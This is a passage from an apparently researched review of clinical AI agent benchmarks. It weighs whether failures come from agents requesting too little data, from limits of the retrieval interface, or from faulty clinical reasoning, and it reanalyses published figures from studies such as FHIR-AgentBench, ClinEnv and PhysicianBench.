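It also gives little support to the claim that models stop too soon. Consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than successful ones, and for most models slightly longer. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but one was right almost twice as often as the other. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the quality of questions matters, not the number. That goes a little too far, because difficult cases take longer and are also more likely to be misdiagnosed, which could hide a benefit from asking more. GLM 5.3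 Flash, the most accurate model, also requested far more tests than any other.

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, separates the effect of how many facts a model has from the effect of which facts it has. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 worked on 181 cases that it could diagnose from complete information. After three requests, it had obtained 2.1 facts on average and was right 33% of the time. Ling then let the model see the whole case, without the diagnosis, and pick the most useful facts. With the same number of these facts per case, accuracy was 63%.

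This comparison sets a very high standard because the model chose the second set of facts after seeing every test result, which no doctor can do when deciding what tests to order. Still, it shows that requesting too little is only part of the problem. Accuracy rose to 52.5% after twelve requests, but this was still lower than with about two well-chosen facts.

The model also wasted many requests, with about 25% repeating information it already had and 16% matching nothing in the case. When Ling replaced free-text requests with a menu that listed the available items but not their results, accuracy after three requests stayed at 31.7%. At least in this test, awkward wording doesn't explain why the model missed useful facts.

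### How much doctors request

Experienced doctors provide one standard for judging whether a model has asked for enough information. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) compared their agent, MIRA, with doctors in a simulated emergency department. MIRA runs on GPT-4o, with another OpenAI model for planning, and requests tests through a FHIR server. The cases come from real hospital patients, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia.

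In 311 cases, MIRA requested about 51% of the blood tests that the hospital had done in the first 24 hours. Four board-certified physicians requested 28%, and a second group of six doctors, most of them still in training, requested 35%. MIRA made the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for the board-certified physicians and 71.1% for the second group. It also requested a physical examination more often than either group, though the doctors ordered slightly more imaging.

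An agent built on a 2024 model requested more blood tests than the doctors did, but still only about half of those on record. Judged by utilization, everyone in the study stopped early. The hospital's list probably includes many routine results that nobody needed for the diagnosis, since the average patient had 36 blood values. A utilization of 50% is therefore compatible with good clinical work, and the 57% in the first two rounds of OncoRounds does not prove there is a problem.

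Broad requests were easy for MIRA because it could select many blood tests in a single call, while the models in OncoRounds needed a separate turn for each item. The doctors had to tick each blood value individually in a long list, without the ready-made panels that hospitals normally offer, which may have reduced the number they ordered. Ferber and colleagues didn't test whether the extra blood tests explained MIRA's better diagnoses. MIRA may also have interpreted the same results more accurately, or known these eight conditions better than doctors from other specialties did.

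## The view that the interface determines what is retrieved

On this view, the records a model retrieves depend mainly on the tools it can call, the number of calls it may make, the instructions in its prompt and how the hospital stores the data. If a model doesn't request a record, it may have had no practical way to find it, in which case better tools would help more than a more persistent model. Much of the evidence comes from FHIR-AgentBench, because Lee and colleagues gave the same models the same questions and changed only the tools and the number of calls.

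### How FHIR-AgentBench works

The questions come from EHRSQL-2024, an earlier dataset built on questions from over 200 healthcare professionals. Lee and colleagues kept the ones that concern a single patient and that the FHIR data can answer, such as when a patient last had a phosphate test. This left 2,931 questions, which follow only 80 templates, according to Verily's *Introducing FHIR-AgentBench* (2025). Verily, a health technology company, developed the benchmark with researchers at KAIST in South Korea and at MIT.

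The records come from 100 de-identified intensive-care patients. EHRSQL-2024 used a tidied version of the data, with drug names in lower case and dates moved to a fixed year. Lee and colleagues reversed these changes, so a drug might again appear as "LORazepam". They added a hint to the question where nobody could guess how the hospital stored something.

An average chart has about 9,000 resources and 3 million tokens, while every model had a context window of 32,000 tokens. A resource therefore averages about 330 tokens, and the window has room for roughly 100 of them, or 1% of the chart. Most questions (80%) require at most two resources, and those with an empty answer require none. The other 20% require about 70 on average, with a maximum of 2,257. An agent can't tell from a question's wording how many resources it needs, because the same question can require very different numbers for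 different patients.

OpenAI's o4-mini judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 500.

### The same model with different tools

One tool lets the agent write its own FHIR search queries, with filters for codes and dates. A simpler tool, the retriever, takes a patient's ID and a resource type and returns every resource of that type. It can also return a single resource if the agent has its ID. Some agents could make only one retrieval call, while others could make several and look at the results in between. Some could also run Python code on what they had retrieved. These are the results for o4-mini:

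| Design | Recall | Precision | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own query, one call | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Retriever, one call | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Retriever, one call, code | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Retriever, several calls | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Retriever, several calls, code | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Recall rose from 0.43 to 0.58 and then 0.71 with the same model. The other three models followed the same pattern. Llama 3.3 70B gained the most, from 0.40 with its own queries to 0.78 with one retriever call and 0.80 with several, so nearly all of its improvement came from the simpler tool. To write a good query, a model has to know which codes the hospital uses, whereas to use the retriever it only has to supply an ID and a resource type.

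Writing queries is sometimes the better option, though. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), another test on real FHIR records, compares models that write a query for a program to execute with models that read retrieved records. Queries were more reliable and efficient for large charts, but reading the records gave competitive accuracy when the relevant records fit in the model's input.

In FHIR-AgentBench, the ability to run code hardly changed what the agents retrieved, but it raised answer correctness from 0.20 to 0.50 when agents could make several calls. A model that can't run code has to read everything it retrieves, and one patient's Observations can far exceed 32,000 tokens. If it can run code, the records go into a workspace, where a short program can pick out a few relevant ones from thousands.

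Irrelevant records seem to make answers worse even when no needed records are missing. Among questions with perfect recall, o4-mini answered correctly more often when precision was higher, whichever design it used. Lee and colleagues conclude that irrelevant records make it harder to find and use the right ones. This is plausible, especially with such a small context window, but the comparison is between different questions. Precision was about 0.30 on questions about Encounters and 0.02 on questions about Observations, and the Observations questions may be harder for other reasons. Even at the highest precision, correctness was far from 100%.

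The prompts may also have limited the agents' searches. Lee and colleagues told the single-call agents "Do not plan ahead" and told all the agents not to get stuck or repeat the same action. These instructions help to prevent endless loops, but they could discourage another search after an empty result. Nobody has tested the agents without them, just as nobody has tested the Stanford app without its line about reducing requests.

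### Which records went missing

Results differ widely between resource types, which the averages don't show. The next table gives o4-mini's results by the resource type each question needs. The numbers of questions were inferred from the published percentages.

| Type needed | Questions | Recall: own query | Recall: one retriever call | Recall: several calls | Correct: several calls | Correct: several calls, code |
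|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter | 392 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Procedure | 108 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Condition | 35 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Observation | 1,146 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Medication or MedicationRequest | 498 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| None (empty answer) | 701 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.74 |

The remaining 51 questions concern Patient and Location resources.

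Condition records are the clearest case of an interface causing retrieval gaps. To check whether a patient received any diagnosis during their first hospital visit, an agent may have to find the visit and then the diagnoses. With one call, o4-mini had a recall of 0.40. With several calls, it retrieved all the records it needed and answered 97% of the questions correctly without using code. But only 35 questions involve these records.

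On medication questions, o4-mini had a recall of exactly 0 but a precision of 0.16 with one retriever call. This is impossible under the usual definition of recall, because a precision above 0 means that some of the retrieved records were needed. The figures make sense if a question counted towards recall only when the agent had retrieved every needed record. A question about a drug usually requires both a MedicationRequest and the Medication it refers to, and one call for one type can't return both. The 0 would then mean that o4-mini never retrieved a complete set, even though it often found the prescriptions.

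With several calls, the agent could follow the link from the prescription to the drug, but it obtained everything it needed for only 19% of the medication questions. The tool may be part of the reason, since a Medication has no direct link to a patient and the agent may have to look up each drug by its ID. Knorr and colleagues built a retrieval tool that follows these links automatically when a model requests a patient's Medications. Even after training, their model did worse on medication questions than on others because it didn't reliably match the prescriptions to the drugs.

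Missing Observations are harder to explain by the interface. A single retriever call can get all of a patient's Observations, yet the agent that could make several calls still lacked needed ones in 39% of these questions. It must often have requested the wrong record type or under-requested by stopping before it requested the right one. Some runs may also have failed because the results were too large for the context window. The published figures don't separate these causes.

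Without code, the agent could make almost no use of the Observations it retrieved. Its recall was 0.61, but only 1% of its answers were correct.

### How individual searches failed

The interface explains some of the retrieval failures in Lee and colleagues' study, described earlier, better than others. The agent that looked for ostomy output among Procedures instead of Observations had the right name and dates, and much the same code would probably have worked on Observations. It could have tried another resource type after finding no matches, but a description of where this hospital keeps such measurements might have made a second attempt unnecessary.

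The respiratory-rate failure depended much more on the tool, because the agent's own query specified a standard code that the hospital didn't use. With the retriever, the agent would have requested all Observations regardless of code, including the reading it missed.

The interface alone caused the ultrasound failure, because no model could have retrieved both the hospital visit and its Procedures with a single call limited to one record type.

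Other agents retrieved the right records but misinterpreted them. One had to count how often a patient had come to the hospital in the past year. It counted two Encounters, but one was an outpatient visit, so the correct answer was 1. Another agent had to count a patient's hemoglobin tests. It fetched all 176 Observations but searched them for the word "hemoglobin" instead of the test's code, which gave three results instead of two.

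Verily attributes most of the failures to the structure of FHIR. That explanation fits these two errors, since both agents misunderstood how the data distinguish one kind of visit or test from another. But neither agent was missing a record, so better retrieval would not have helped.

### What the recall figures measure

Because the retriever returns all resources of a type, recall mostly measures whether the agent chose the right type. An agent that requests a patient's Observations gets all the needed ones even if it doesn't know which ones matter. An agent that writes its own queries also has to get the codes and dates right. Part of the rise in recall from 0.43 to 0.58 therefore comes from the tool making the task easier, and doesn't show that the agent is better at judging which data to request.

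The scoring of empty questions also inflates the averages. Under the rule described earlier, retrieving records for such a question should lower precision but not affect recall. But the breakdown by type gives every design a precision of 1.00 on these questions. And the overall recall of the first four designs matches the breakdown only if all 701 empty questions count as perfect retrieval.

Without those questions, o4-mini's recall is about 0.25 with its own queries, 0.45 with one retriever call and 0.62 with several. The designs differ more than in the overall figures, which strengthens the case that the interface matters. Adding code to the agent with several calls gives a recall of 0.63, so the drop from 0.71 to 0.68 in the overall figures probably doesn't mean that code lowers recall.

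The empty questions also affect answer correctness. Over all questions, o4-mini scored higher with its own queries (0.25) than with several retriever calls and no code (0.20), even though it retrieved far fewer of the needed records. On the questions that need records, it scored lower with its own queries (0.20 against 0.23). When no record exists, a query that returns nothing leads to the right answer even if the query was faulty. About half of the improvement from adding code also comes from empty questions, but correctness on the questions that need records still rose substantially, from 0.23 to 0.43.

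### Missing instructions

A benchmark can also make retrieval easier by giving the model the codes it needs. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that two doctors wrote for 100 patient profiles, which contain about 785,000 records. The agents had nine functions for searching and adding to the records, and at most eight rounds per task. A question about a patient's magnesium level comes with the code for magnesium, the current time and the required unit. An agent with this information is unlikely to repeat the respiratory-rate error.

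In the first version, with 100 tasks, GPT-4o completed 72%. On the half of the tasks that only required looking something up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 84%. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best model completed about 70% of the 300 tasks in the published version. Scores have since risen, and *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94% for both its own model and the best frontier model in its comparison. Before training, the paper's own model mostly failed when adding entries to the record, for example by leaving out a required field.

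Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, examined why earlier agents failed on MedAgentBench. Some agents reported that a patient had no recent potassium result when the chart contained one. Mantravadi and colleagues suspect that these agents filtered by the wrong times or wrote incomplete queries. Other agents retrieved an old result instead of the latest one because their queries didn't sort by date. An agent that takes the first result from an unsorted list can easily report last month's potassium level as today's, and nothing about the result itself looks wrong.

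Mantravadi and colleagues then created 600 new tasks in the same format, 200 of which only required retrieving a lab value. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 42.5% of these retrieval tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 54.5%. After the researchers added a prompt instruction to sort by date, both models reached 100%. If these figures are right, the models could already retrieve the values and lacked only that instruction. The figures deserve some caution because the paper calls its success rates "projected" without explaining the word.

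Even with the instruction, the agents often failed the harder tasks. GPT-4o-mini calculated a 24-hour average correctly in 28% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 64%. When the agents had to decide whether a value was abnormal and order treatment accordingly, they succeeded in 32% and 38% of cases, respectively. Mantravadi and colleagues attribute some of the wrong averages to measurements missing from the time window, so an apparent arithmetic error can result from incomplete retrieval.

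### An experiment with one added sentence

The strongest evidence that small details of an interface change what models retrieve comes from a controlled experiment in *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). To answer questions such as whether a patient received a certain vaccine during their most recent completed visit, agents had to find the visit and then search for records linked to it. FHIR makes this harder because the status of a completed visit is "finished", and "completed" isn't a valid value.

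Cuturrufo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 3,600 tasks from 225 synthetic patients, once with the ordinary question and once with a note explaining the status. The records and tools were the same both times. Success required the right answer, a complete search where the task called for one, and references to exactly the right records. The success rate rose from 40.7% to 51.3% with the note.

In 900 of the tasks, the chart contained no evidence either way, so the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. The note increased the number of these tasks in which Luna found the right visit from 661 to all 900, but the share it labeled correctly fell from 49% to 29%. Without the note, Luna could fail to find the visit, report insufficient evidence and be right by accident. With the note, it found the visit but more often misinterpreted the records, a weakness in reasoning that the retrieval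 failures had hidden.

The note's effect also depended heavily on the model. In a second group of patients, it raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success from 36% to 80% but made no clear difference for Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Qwen already found the visit in more than 99% of cases without the note, so its retrieval could hardly improve.

Extra guidance can hurt performance. Cuturrufo and colleagues compared four relevant notes with irrelevant notes of the same length. The relevant notes raised success by about 7 percentage points on average, but the one about lab values and other Observations made both tested models worse. It listed the statuses that make a result usable but left out other rules, such as how to treat canceled tests, and the models more often gave positive answers that the records didn't support.

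The number of links between records also matters. For questions about one claim, Luna succeeded in 49% of cases when it had to go from a visit to a clinical record, but in only 9% when there was another record in between, such as a diagnostic report. The status note, a single sentence, raised this only to 13%. The longer questions may also have been harder in other ways.

### The right patient but the wrong hospital stay

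Some links aren't in the data, and the agent has to work them out. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinLens*, tested this with 126 analysis tasks on real patients' data. The agents worked directly on files of lab results, notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds, with no FHIR server to query. An X-ray file might identify the patient and the time but not the hospital stay, so the agent had to find the stay by comparing the X-ray's time with the patient's admission dates.

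Zhu and colleagues tested ten combinations of a model and agent software, checking in order whether each submission had the required files, the right patient, the right episode, the right time window, a valid analysis and the right answer. An episode could be a hospital admission, an intensive-care stay or a particular examination. Of 1,010 submissions, 899 passed the patient check, but only 59 also passed the episode check. Agents linked one X-ray to several admissions, or compared two non-consecutive heart ultrasounds when the task asked for consecutive ones.

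These errors have the same effect as a retrieval gap, since the agent analyzes the wrong set of records. They occur even though all the files are available, so better access alone can't prevent them. A data format that showed which hospital stay each examination belonged to could prevent some of them.

ClinLens probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues selected tasks that were difficult for earlier agents, and a submission fails the episode check if it breaks any of the task's detailed rules for choosing records. All ten combinations used either GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of the submissions that failed the check, 55 still had the correct final answer.

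### How much depends on the model

If the interface determined what models retrieve, different models with the same tools should perform about equally. The results of Lee and colleagues partly support this. When models wrote their own queries, all four had recall between 0.40 and 0.44. When they made several retriever calls and used code, their answer correctness ranged only from 0.44 to 0.50. Verily concludes that a larger model wouldn't solve the problem. The company reports that an automated process for improving its agent raised correctness from 50% to 80% and recall from 70% to 90%, but it doesn't describe the changes in enough detail to show which helped.

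Four models are too few to support that conclusion, and later results contradict it. Knorr and colleagues ran a wider range of models on 424 of the same questions with one set of tools. Among the Qwen3 models, correctness rose with size, from 11% at 4 billion parameters to 39% at 32 billion, and the much larger GLM-5 reached 59%. Training on the benchmark also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's correctness from 20% to 77% with the tools unchanged.

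Similarly, on ClinLens, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 54% of the tasks correctly in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while GPT-5.6 Luna answered 15% correctly in the same software. Changing the general-purpose software around Luna made less difference, as its scores stayed between 12% and 21%. These figures measure correct answers, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from retrieval.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five agent programs on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They estimated that the agent program, including how well it suited a particular model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The rest came from differences between the models and from chance variation between runs.

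The agent program mattered much more for some tasks than this average suggests. On one set of questions, which required finding a fact in a patient history too long for the context window, Gemma 4 26B answered 49% correctly in an agent program called ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex. But the programs usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how accurate they were on questions that all of them answered. Part of their effect therefore comes from agents not finishing the task, which is a different problem from failing to find a record.

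## The view that reasoning, not retrieval, limits the answer

A model can have the right records and still give the wrong answer. In FHIR-AgentBench, letting o4-mini run code more than doubled its answer correctness without improving its retrieval. According to the third view, models normally see enough of the chart but can't use it to make good decisions. Lu and colleagues make the main case for this view with ClinEnv, where a model has to choose treatments as well as diagnoses.

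### How ClinEnv works

The cases are 3,509 real admissions of 1,809 patients to one American medical center. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the discharge notes, listed the decisions the treating doctors made, and located each one in the patient's timeline. A stage consists of the events leading up to a decision, and most cases end with a stage for the discharge diagnoses. About half the cases have three or more stages.

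In one case, a woman came in with chest pain and anemia. Her doctors looked for bleeding with an endoscopy, then started her on iron tablets and later tramadol for rib pain. A model playing her doctor has to make these three decisions in turn. It sees no clinical data until it requests some from the simulated patient, nurse, laboratory or history. Lu and colleagues tell it how many drugs, procedures or diagnoses to submit. Before the next stage, the software replaces the model's decisions with the real doctors', so a wrong decision doesn't affect the rest of the case.

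The main score is decision F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall here refer to decisions, not records. Precision is the credit the model earns divided by the number of decisions it submitted, and recall is the same credit divided by the number of decisions the real doctors made. These two counts are normally equal, so F1 is the average credit per decision.

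The scoring allows partial credit. For a drug, the model gets 0 if it chooses the wrong action (start, stop, switch or adjust). If the action is right, it gets 1 for the right drug and less for a related one. In the woman's case, GPT-5.4 chose ferrous sulfate and her doctors had chosen ferrous gluconate, a different iron salt, so its answer should earn 0.8. For diagnoses and procedures, the credit depends on how close the model's answer is to the right code in the international classification.

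### Why Lu and colleagues blame reasoning

Lu and colleagues tested seven models. They use "management" for decisions about drugs and procedures, as opposed to diagnoses.

| Model | Decision F1 | F1, diagnosis stages | F1, management stages | Coverage | Turns per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.258 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.254 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 4.4 |
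| Gemma 3 27B | 0.228 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.226 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.202 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.197 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 8.8 |

GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, so current models may well do better. But every model was much better at diagnosis than at management. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that recognizing a patient's disease is far easier for models than deciding what to do about it.

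Lu and colleagues draw a more direct argument from long admissions. GPT-5.4's F1 on management decisions fell from 0.21 at the first such stage to below 0.03 by the fourth, even as its queries rose from about four per stage to over fifty. Its coverage, the share of key facts it obtained, stayed near 0.45, so they conclude that something other than access made its decisions worse.

They also compared coverage and decision F1 stage by stage. The correlation was 0.08 across all models and 0.04 for GPT-5.4 alone, so models made hardly any better decisions at stages where they found out more. They concluded that "clinical reasoning, not information access, is the binding constraint".

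### Whether the models had enough information

Steady coverage shows that retrieval didn't get worse in the later stages, but retrieval may have been inadequate throughout. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the key facts on average. It obtained 89% of the nurse's facts but only 25% of the laboratory's, and many treatment decisions depend on laboratory results. For example, the anemic woman's blood counts were the reason to give her iron.

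Coverage also measures how many of the key facts a model obtains, regardless of which ones its answer depends on. Each source holds about 33 key facts on average, so a model could obtain 30 of them and still lack the one that would have changed its answer.

For the same reason, the correlation of 0.08 is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that each management decision depends on a single fact, that the model's chance of having this fact equals its coverage, and that it decides correctly 40% of the time with the fact and never without it. With an average coverage of 0.43, the model would be right 17% of the time, which happens to match GPT-5.4's score. If coverage varied between stages with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between coverage and correct decisions would be only about 0.11, even though every correct decision requires the fact. With a standard deviation of 0.2,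 it would be about 0.21. Real decisions are surely more complicated, but a correlation near zero is possible even with a serious retrieval problem.

Coverage and decision F1 are strongly correlated across the seven models (0.865). This seems to favor the view that retrieval limits the answer but, like the correlation in OncoRounds, it may only show that stronger models score higher on both.

The late stages are also hard to interpret because a stage ends after 60 turns and each query takes one turn. If GPT-5.4 averaged more than fifty queries in these stages, it probably ran out of turns in some of them before it could submit anything. Those stages would score 0, but the scores would be weak evidence about its clinical reasoning. Few stages can have been this long, because GPT-5.4 averaged only nine turns per stage overall, so the steep decline may rest on a small number of very long admissions.

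The judge compares only the replies from the current stage with everything in the chart up to that point, so a model gets no credit for a fact it received at an earlier stage and didn't request again. The models keep their earlier conversations, so by the later stages they may have considerably more information than their coverage suggests. This possibility favors Lu and colleagues' argument.

The simulated sources were sometimes wrong, too. The anemic woman had already had an endoscopy when GPT-5.4 asked her and her nurse whether she had had one, but she didn't think so and the nurse found no record of it. It isn't clear that a better question would have helped.

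The most useful test would compare a model that has to request records with the same model given the whole chart. ClinEnv has a "direct mode" that provides the whole chart, but Lu and colleagues report no scores for it. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which diagnostic success fell by about 20% on average when agents had to collect the information themselves. Ravenda and colleagues also found a substantial loss in every model they tested. Both studies concern diagnosis, though, and the view that reasoning limits the answer is most plausible for treatment, where a model with the full chart might still choose the wrong drug.

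### Reasonable decisions that score as wrong

A low F1 doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning either. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ClinEnv measures agreement with what the doctors did, so a reasonable alternative can count as a mistake. In one published example, the model and the treating team chose different treatments for a patient with pancreatitis and severe abdominal pain. One chose intravenous fluids and the other chose the painkiller hydromorphone, so the model scored 0, even though patients with pancreatitis often need both.

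The anemic woman's medication records already listed tramadol in the first stage, yet the correct answer two stages later was to start it. A model that had read the records carefully might therefore have ruled tramadol out.

The models also lose a lot of credit under the rule about actions. GPT-5.4 chose the right action for 56% of its medication decisions. Always answering "start" would have done better, since 79% of the recorded decisions were to start a drug. Lu and colleagues still seem right that choosing the drug is the harder part. GPT-5.4's average medication score was 0.097, so it averaged only about 0.17 on the decisions where it chose the right action.

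The diagnosis scores, in contrast, may overstate the models' ability. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, acid reflux and diabetes are among the most common diagnoses in ClinEnv, and a patient's history often names them. The histories may also contain hints from doctors who already knew the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) studied this with the hospital database that ClinEnv uses. Four models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. They were right in 25.4% of cases when given information recorded at or before the patient's arrival, 39.7% when given a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, and 45.3% when given the history from the discharge note. Removing the names of diagnoses from the texts didn't narrow the gap.

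Zhu, Li and Mao didn't test ClinEnv. They also call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because a doctor at the bedside would have learned some of the same history by asking. But ClinEnv's simulated patient answers from this kind of history, so some of the difference between 0.51 for diagnosis and 0.17 for management may come from the materials and the scoring.

ClinEnv's evidence doesn't establish that access to information is unimportant, and Lu and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. In their abstract, they present the results as evidence of an "information-acquisition gap". Later they describe competence on ClinEnv as a matter of clinical judgment, in which they include selecting the right test. If choosing what to request is part of reasoning, then failing to request a test is a reasoning failure. Braitsch and colleagues would call the same omission an information-seeking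 failure, so the two views differ less than they appear to.

### PhysicianBench

In *PhysicianBench* (May 2026), Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues sorted their agents' failures by type, which seems a more direct way to compare retrieval with reasoning. Their 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a Stanford specialist for advice. The agent searches the patient's records on a FHIR server, decides what to do, places any orders and writes a note or plan. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, with a limit of 100 turns.

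Each task has several checkpoints, with 670 across all tasks, and the agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 31.7%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. GPT-5.5 completed only 28% of the tasks in all three of its attempts.

The failed checkpoints divide as follows:

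| Model | Clinical reasoning | Data retrieval | Documentation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.5% | 10.0% | 28.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 58.3% | 12.4% | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |
| Average of 12 models | 50.4% | 12.4% | 18.4% | 18.8% |

In an action failure, the agent typically recommended something in its note but never placed the order. In a documentation failure, the note lacks something it should contain. Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck, and retrieval failures make up no more than about 15% of any model's failures.

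However, these are shares of the failures, so they depend on how many checkpoints of each type the tasks have. One published task, about a patient with adrenal insufficiency, has one checkpoint for retrieval, three for reasoning, one for action and one for documentation. If every task had this mix and every checkpoint were equally hard, 50% of the failures would be in reasoning and about 17% in each of the other categories. The actual averages are close to that, though this task may not be typical of the other 99. The failure rate within each category would be a better measure of which part is hardest.

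Liu and colleagues may also have reduced retrieval failures by telling every agent to "retrieve all relevant clinical data before writing your assessment". The Stanford app's prompt, by contrast, included an instruction to limit requests.

The retrieval category is broader than a retrieval gap. Liu and colleagues define it as failing to "query or surface" the required data, so it also covers records that the agent fetched but didn't mention in its answer. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most common subtype was "not retrieved". This label could apply to a record the agent never requested or to one that its queries missed, so even this subtype doesn't single out cases where the agent requested too little.

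The reasoning failures of these two models are better evidence for the third view. Most were incomplete answers or near misses, where the agent's answer was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Outright wrong conclusions were rare. A missing record could explain some of these omissions, but a model usually doesn't need another record to recommend follow-up tests for a new drug.

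Yet when Liu and colleagues compared the two models directly, they suggested that GPT-5.5 answered more accurately because it explored the records more deeply. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the chart, for example by saying that a patient wasn't taking a type of acid-reducing drug that the chart listed. GPT-5.5 made many more tool calls on the tasks where it did better. Their explanation fits poorly with their conclusion that reasoning is the main bottleneck. However, making more calls doesn't reliably go with better results for models in general. Kimi K2.6 made slightly more calls than GPT-5.5, 42.4 per task against 41.9, but completed only 17% of the tasks. Across all 12 models, the correlation between calls and success is about 0.3.

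### One mistake, several failed checkpoints

The adrenal task shows how hard it can be to assign a failure to one stage. A 69-year-old woman took hydrocortisone because her body made too little cortisol. She felt worse, and the agent had to decide whether her dose was adequate. In the primary form of this condition, the adrenal glands are damaged, and patients often need a second drug, fludrocortisone. She had the secondary form, in which the glands lack the signal to make cortisol, and fludrocortisone could have harmed her.

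Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 tool calls. The patient's list of diagnoses didn't specify which form of adrenal insufficiency she had, but the model found a note that described "known secondary adrenal insufficiency" and gave the cause. It called the note very informative, but then concluded that she had the primary form, mainly because her level of the hormone renin was high, and recommended fludrocortisone. Her laboratory results also showed that her aldosterone was not low, which argues against the primary form.

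This is a very clear reasoning failure, since the agent had read the answer and rejected it. But it failed four of the six checkpoints, one in each category. It failed a retrieval checkpoint because its plan left out a diagnosis it had fetched, and a documentation checkpoint because its diagnosis was wrong. The action failure was separate, as the agent mentioned a referral to a cardiologist but never ordered it.

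Suppose the agent had never searched the notes. It would have failed the retrieval checkpoint because it didn't know the cause of her condition. It would probably have guessed the wrong form and failed the same reasoning and documentation checkpoints. The scores would be the same as before, but this time the missing note would have caused the failures.

An early retrieval gap can therefore show up later as a reasoning failure. Liu and colleagues recognize this kind of effect for documentation, where errors carried over from earlier steps were the most common subtype for the two leading models. But they classify each failed checkpoint by what it tests, which doesn't show what caused the failure. If every retrieval failure led to two reasoning failures and one documentation failure, missing or unmentioned data would account for about half of all failed checkpoints instead of 12%. That assumption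 is extreme, and the large number of near misses suggests that the true share is much lower, but it can't be determined from the published percentages.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers who study agents outside medicine have tried to trace failures to their source. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the agent fail. By this rule, the hypothetical agent that never searched the notes made a retrieval error, even if it also made errors later. *DeFA* (2026) adds a causal test. For each suspicious step, a language model judges whether the agent could have acted correctly and whether doing so would have made it succeed.

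Both rules are better than counting failed checkpoints, but they are hard to apply. *FALAT* (2026) points out that the steps after an early mistake can each look reasonable while passing the mistake on. For example, a treatment plan for the primary form of adrenal insufficiency may be sensible for a patient who has it, so the plan alone may not reveal a wrong diagnosis. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that human labels for the decisive step are expensive and often ambiguous, partly because choosing it can take expert knowledge. Models aren't yet a reliable substitute for human labelers. On the Who&When benchmark, reviewed in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), even leading models did very badly at locating the step where a failure began.

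Under-requesting is especially awkward for these methods because it is an omission. If the agent makes 44 calls but never requests the notes, no particular call is wrong. Searching the notes either after the first call or just before answering would have prevented the failure. The earliest mistake might be the first point where a competent doctor would have looked, but doctors would disagree about where that is.

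Some failures also have two sufficient causes. An agent may lack a record that it would have misread anyway, so correcting the answer would require both supplying the record and improving the reasoning. Something like this happened in the experiment by Cuturrufo and colleagues, where the note that improved GPT-5.6 Luna's retrieval also exposed errors of interpretation.

To separate missing records from faulty reasoning as causes of failure, researchers can rerun the failed cases with the missing records supplied and count how many answers become correct. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a test.

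## Does retrieving more data improve the answer?

Supplying a missing record helps only if the model reads it correctly, so the benefit of better retrieval depends on how often a model lacks a record and how well it uses complete data.

### What each fix can gain

Divide a benchmark's questions into those for which the model retrieved every needed record and those with a retrieval gap. Then:

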